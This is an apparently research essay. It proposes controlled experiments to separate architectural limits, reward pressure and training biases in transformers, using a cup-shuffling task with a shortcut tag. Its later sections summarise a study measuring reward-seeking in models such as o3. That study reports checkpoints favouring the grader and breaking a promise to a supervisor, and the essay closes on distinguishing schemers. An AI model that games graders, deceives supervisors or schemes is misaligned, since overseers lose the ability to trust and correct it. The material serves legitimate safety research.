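A recent experiment by Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), reported in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, comes close to what is needed. They trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, a task that needs only one attention layer. Every network learned to sort the training inputs. When the researchers removed the second attention layer after training, some networks still sorted perfectly while others failed almost completely, so training had found two different solutions. Only the networks that used both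 layers could also sort much longer lists.

When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 26% of 100 runs used both layers. This share rose to 100% when the second layer's initial weights were 30% larger, and fell to zero when the first layer's initial weights were 20% larger.

Both solutions fit within the network's depth, and no penalty favoured using fewer layers, so the preference looks like a training bias. With equal initial weights, there was a 74% majority for one layer, but a small change to those weights reversed the preference. It therefore came from the particular set-up rather than from a general speed prior in gradient descent.

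*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) reports the opposite for image recognition, where changing the architecture, the training settings or the random seed had no effect on simplicity bias. A preference can be too strong for such changes to affect it, so one that survives a change of seed could still be a training bias. A useful experiment therefore needs a task on which training sometimes finds each solution.

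### A proposed task with a list and a tag

The sorting experiment had no reward for brevity and no computation too long for the network. The proposal below adds both. Nobody appears to have run it in full, so its predictions are untested.

A transformer receives a list of k shuffles of five cups and must name the cup that ends up in first place. Each input also has 16 slots for a coloured tag. In training, the colour always matches the correct cup, so the network can either work through the shuffles in k serial steps or read the tag. During testing, the tag matches a different cup, so the answer shows which solution the network is using, as in the earlier cue-conflict experiments.

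The network first practises each method separately, on lists without tags and tags without lists, so that it can try both when reinforcement learning begins. In one version, it has to answer immediately with a single token. In another, it may first write out the order of the cups after any shuffle, using one token for each order.

| Factor | Values | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, k | 8, 16, 32 | The amount of serial work, with the same rule |
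| Layers | 4, 8, 16 | How much serial work fits in one forward pass |
| Penalty per written token | 0, 0.0006, 0.0025 | The reward for a short answer |
| Slots containing the tag | 1, 4, 16 | The prominence of the tag, with the same rule |

Together these make 81 combinations. Each needs a control in which the tag's colour is random, so that only the shuffles help. The control shows whether the network can learn the serial solution. Without it, a network that cannot follow the shuffles would look the same as one that can but uses the tag instead.

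The experiment uses five cups because, if TC0 and NC1 differ, transformers have no fixed-depth shortcut for shuffling them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state-tracking tasks into four levels by what a program does with a variable: set it once, overwrite it, update it from its own value (as in adding 5), or swap it with another variable. Transformers with enough numerical precision have fixed-depth shortcuts for the first three levels, but shuffling five cups belongs to the fourth.

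Every shuffle should amount to an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible orders and makes parity useless as a clue. Otherwise, some networks would use parity to narrow down the answer and others would not. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* reports that whether a network used parity varied greatly between training runs, although an extra training task beforehand could steer it either way.

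### Predictions for a limit

If the architecture sets a limit, every run in the immediate-answer controls should fail beyond some list length, however large the reward for a correct answer. Adding layers should raise that length, and the size of the increase would indicate how the network combines the shuffles. If it applied one shuffle per layer, doubling the layers would double the longest list it could handle. If it merged neighbouring shuffles in pairs and needed two layers for each round of merging, 4 layers would handle 4 shuffles, 8 would handle 16, and 16 would handle 256.

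The failure should disappear when the network is allowed to write out intermediate orders. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a similar result for a chain-following task. Under standard assumptions, no fixed number of layers lets a transformer answer every version immediately, but a single-layer transformer can solve the task by writing out the steps.

A sudden failure does not by itself prove a limit. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer numbers. The runs split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose more gradually. Training only one run at each size could therefore make a gradual change in the odds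 of success look like a hard threshold.

The test for a limit is whether any run succeeds. Even 95 failures in 95 runs are compatible with a success rate of about 3%, because at that rate the chance of 95 straight failures is 0.97^95, or 5.5%. To check whether a failure reflects a limit, an experimenter could give the network hints about which shuffles to merge at each layer, or set its weights by hand. If either method produced a working network of the same size, the earlier failures would have come from training.

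### Predictions for reward pressure

The length penalty can affect the choice only when the network may write, since an immediate answer always takes one token. Writing out every order costs kλ, where λ is the penalty per token. If the tag is always right, any positive penalty makes it the better-scoring solution. A more informative version makes the tag wrong in 2% of training examples, so the serial solution earns 0.02 more before the penalty. The two solutions then tie when

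$$k\lambda=0.02$$

For 8 shuffles, the tie comes at a penalty of 0.0025 per token, and for 32 shuffles at about 0.0006.

If reward pressure explains the choice, the share of runs using the shuffles should fall as the penalty passes this point, and lists four times as long should cause the switch at a quarter of the penalty. The fall should be smooth because runs start with different odds and stop before the better solution has fully taken over. A deep network could merge several shuffles between written orders, which would reduce the penalty it incurs, so adding layers should raise the penalty at which it switches to the tag.

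The training program should not divide rewards by their standard deviation, which can make even a tiny penalty powerful.

### Predictions for a training bias

A training bias is the remaining explanation if most runs still rely on the tag when the penalty is zero, both solutions earn the same reward, and the control shows that the network can follow the shuffles. Neither the penalty nor an architectural limit can explain that result. Changing the initial weights or the optimiser may then shift it, as it did in the sorting experiment.

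The other factors help identify which prior is responsible. If reliance on the tag becomes more common as lists get longer, that suggests a speed prior, because the rule for following the shuffles is the same at any length. If it becomes more common as more slots are filled, that suggests a salience prior. Neither result is conclusive. The effect of list length, for example, could also reflect a simplicity prior, because each extra round of computation in an ordinary transformer uses different layers with their own weights, so a longer computation may take more parameters to encode.

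| Change to the experiment | Architectural limit | Reward pressure | Training bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward for a correct answer based on the shuffles | No effect | More runs use the shuffles | Outweighs the bias if large enough |
| More layers | Longer lists become possible | Fewer written tokens needed, so a smaller penalty | Could shift either way |
| No length penalty | No effect | The preference for brevity disappears | The preference remains |
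| Different initial weights or optimiser | No effect | Speed of learning may change, but not which solution scores better | The preference may shift |

### Putting a number on the prior

The experimenter could also answer Shlegeris's question in units of reward by making the tag wrong in a growing share of training examples until equal numbers of runs learned each solution. That share measures the extra reward needed to offset the bias towards the tag.

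The simple growth model used for the ten-to-one odds shows how to interpret this number. Suppose the shuffles start ten times less likely than the tag, and each 1% of extra reward raises their odds by 1% per update. Suppose too that the optimiser's own bias lowers those odds by 0.4% per update. After T updates, the two solutions are equally likely if the extra reward g is approximately

$$g=0.004+\frac{\ln 10}{T}$$

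This is 1.4% after 230 updates, 0.5% after 2,300 and 0.41% after 23,000. The part that shrinks with longer training comes from the starting odds, and the 0.4% that remains comes from the optimiser. Measuring g at several training lengths would separate the two.

Real networks may not follow this curve, and the bias may also depend on list length. Gatmiry and colleagues found that the share of runs using both layers did not consistently rise or fall as training lists got longer. The experimenter should therefore measure g separately for each k.

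### How many training runs?

Each training run counts as one observation. Testing one network on 10,000 questions measures that network's behavior very precisely, but provides little evidence about how often training produces such a network.

Suppose 60% of runs choose the serial solution in one condition and 40% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

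$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6)}{(0.6-0.4)^2}\approx 95$$

runs. Telling 70% from 30% would take only about 21 per condition, but telling 55% from 45% would take nearly 390.

Running each of the 81 combinations 95 times would take 7,695 runs, not counting controls. A smaller plan would start with 12 runs of each, or 972 in total. Each penalty level would then have 324 runs across all the other settings, which is plenty for detecting an average effect. The experimenter could then do 95 runs of each of the few combinations that best distinguish the routes. The experimenter should choose those combinations before the new runs begin, because some of the many possible comparisons will look significant by chance.

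Each run needs new initial weights and a new order of training examples. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes an earlier study in which these two sources of randomness contributed equally to differences between runs on unfamiliar data. The sorting experiment kept the example order fixed, so it measured only the effect of the initial weights.

Some runs will fall between the groups. In a related task, making change with coins, Gatmiry and colleagues found that reliance on the second layer varied continuously. The results should therefore include the share of conflicting questions on which each network followed the shuffles, as well as the number of runs on each side of a cut-off.

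### Unequal scores that look equal

The two solutions may not score equally in practice. If the network applies each shuffle correctly 99.9% of the time, its accuracy after 32 shuffles is 0.999^32, or 96.8%. Using a tag that is always right would earn about 3% more reward. Part of the apparent training bias against long computations would therefore be ordinary reward pressure.

The experimenter can use the controls to correct this. If networks with random tags reach 96.8% accuracy, the experimenter can make the tag wrong in 3.2% of examples in the main runs. The experimenter should also compare final training rewards between runs in which the network relied on the shuffles and runs in which it relied on the tag.

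### Changing depth and nothing else

Extra layers add parameters as well as steps. One way to keep the parameter count roughly constant is to make deeper networks narrower. The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so 16 layers of width 256 have about as many parameters as 4 layers of width 512.

Width also affects the choice. In the sorting experiment, with numbers drawn from 1 to 256, every run used both layers at a width of 32 and none did at a width of 80. A looped transformer avoids this problem because extra loops raise its opaque serial depth (as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it) without changing its width or parameter count. But looping may change how the network learns. The strongest evidence would be an effect that appeared in all three cases: with extra layers at constant width, with extra layers at a constant parameter count, and with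 extra loops.

### Shortcuts and written work

A shallow network can use a parallel shortcut to solve what looks like a long serial task, which can hide a limit. To help detect this, a second task replaces the cups with a clock hand that has 60 positions. Each instruction moves the hand forward by some amount, and the network has to name which fifth of the dial the hand stops in. Both tasks have the same number of states and possible answers, but in the clock task a network can add up all the moves in parallel. If extra layers helped with long lists of shuffles but not with long lists of clock moves, the number of states could not explain the difference.

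According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is an open question when gradient-based training favours algebraic shortcuts over step-by-step or tree-like methods. An experimenter can investigate this by copying internal states from one input to another at different layers to see how much of the list each layer has combined.

Proofs cannot replace the controls. Earlier theory ruled out parity for a class of recurrent networks, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that such networks succeeded on tasks of the same level. The proof assumed exact arithmetic, and the paper shows that rounding can make the computation possible. But transformers failed to learn the fourth level even on sequences like those in training, so the controls for the cups may fail well before any theoretical limit.

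Written reasoning is easier to control. In the immediate-answer version, the program should accept only one of the five answer tokens and then stop, because letting the model write out any order would defeat the test of depth.

### Penalties that leave a trace

A network may keep avoiding long computations after the penalty is removed, as the model in the earlier spelling test did, so the runs without a penalty must start from weights that were never trained with one. This rules out most commercial language models, because their full training history is not public, and favors training small networks from scratch.

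Another experiment could measure how long the penalty's effect lasts after the penalty is removed. The experimenter would train networks with the penalty until they relied on the tag, then remove it and continue training with a tag that was still correct in every example. If the networks kept using the tag, past reward pressure would have created a preference that now acted like a training bias. Making the tag wrong in 1% of examples would then test how easily new reward could reverse that preference.

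### From tags to motives

Researchers could apply the same approach to motives if they could measure them. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes about the grader.

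The researchers fine-tune a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as though some fact were true. In one example, the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer explicit loops. A second copy of the model receives documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then write ordinary code. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

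$$R_{\text{grader prefers them}}-R_{\text{users prefer them}}$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The reversal is necessary because a model given only the grader's preferences might treat them as the users' preferences too. The documents describe what people and graders prefer, but never how an AI responds, so the model can't copy its behaviour from them.

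To test the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right target each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. The researchers blame weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

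They then applied the measure to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between the other parties changed much less. The trend toward the grader was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

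Another test concerned honesty. The model could finish a task only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then using it anyway. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests had a similar effect, raising its average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

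### Weaknesses of the measure

The o3 results come from one training run, so they cannot show how often such training increases reward-seeking. Each figure also comes from a single fine-tune per set of beliefs. When the researchers repeated one fine-tune five times on a smaller model, the results ranged only from 82% to 86%, but the repeats shared more than 80% of their documents.

The later checkpoint also mentioned the invented preferences more often in its chain of thought. The gap still grew when Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model correctly recalled the preferences in its reasoning. However, on the ten sets of tasks added for o3, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. A gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model doesn't care about the grader or that it didn't think of the documents.

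The documents can also have side effects. In the honesty test, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect the documents made honesty more salient, whichever party favoured it. Comparing two copies cancels much of this effect only if it is about equally strong in both.

The method may also stop working on more capable models. In a discussion under *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expected that such models might recognise the invented facts as false.

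### A factorial experiment on reward-seeking

The o3 results do not show which route increased reward-seeking. Some training tasks may have rewarded the model for ignoring its instructions, which would be reward pressure. Training may also have strengthened a habit of thinking about the grader only because that habit accompanied correct answers, which would be a training bias.

An experiment could separate the three routes by training many copies of a small language model on coding tasks. Depending on the copy, ignoring the instructions would be the only way to earn the reward in 0%, 1% or 5% of the tasks. If reward pressure were responsible, the tendency to favour the grader over the instructions should increase with this share. If the tendency grew during training even at 0%, where following the instructions scores just as well, that would point to a training bias. Varying the documents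 the model is trained on before reinforcement learning would test for a salience prior.

A depth limit is harder to test. If reasoning about what the grader wants does not fit in a model's layers, the gap should disappear when the model must answer immediately, and return when a deeper model must do the same. But the gap might also disappear because a shallow model can't recall the invented preferences without writing them down. A control could use models trained to follow either users or leadership, with documents about both that don't mention the grader.

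The amount of training required is another obstacle. Each measurement takes two fine-tunes of about 20 million tokens each, so measuring 95 models in one condition would take about 3.8 billion tokens, even with only one coding feature and one pair of parties. Fewer models might be enough if the gap varied little between runs, which a small pilot could check.

This experiment would still not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from a schemer, since both follow the grader during training. Researchers at Apollo have proposed varying a different belief, about whether the grader has any power over the model's long-term goals. One copy of the model would learn that developers use the grader's verdict to decide whether to modify it, and the other that the verdict has no consequences. A schemer should stop trying to please a grader it believes is powerless, while a model that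 values the grader's approval for its own sake should not.
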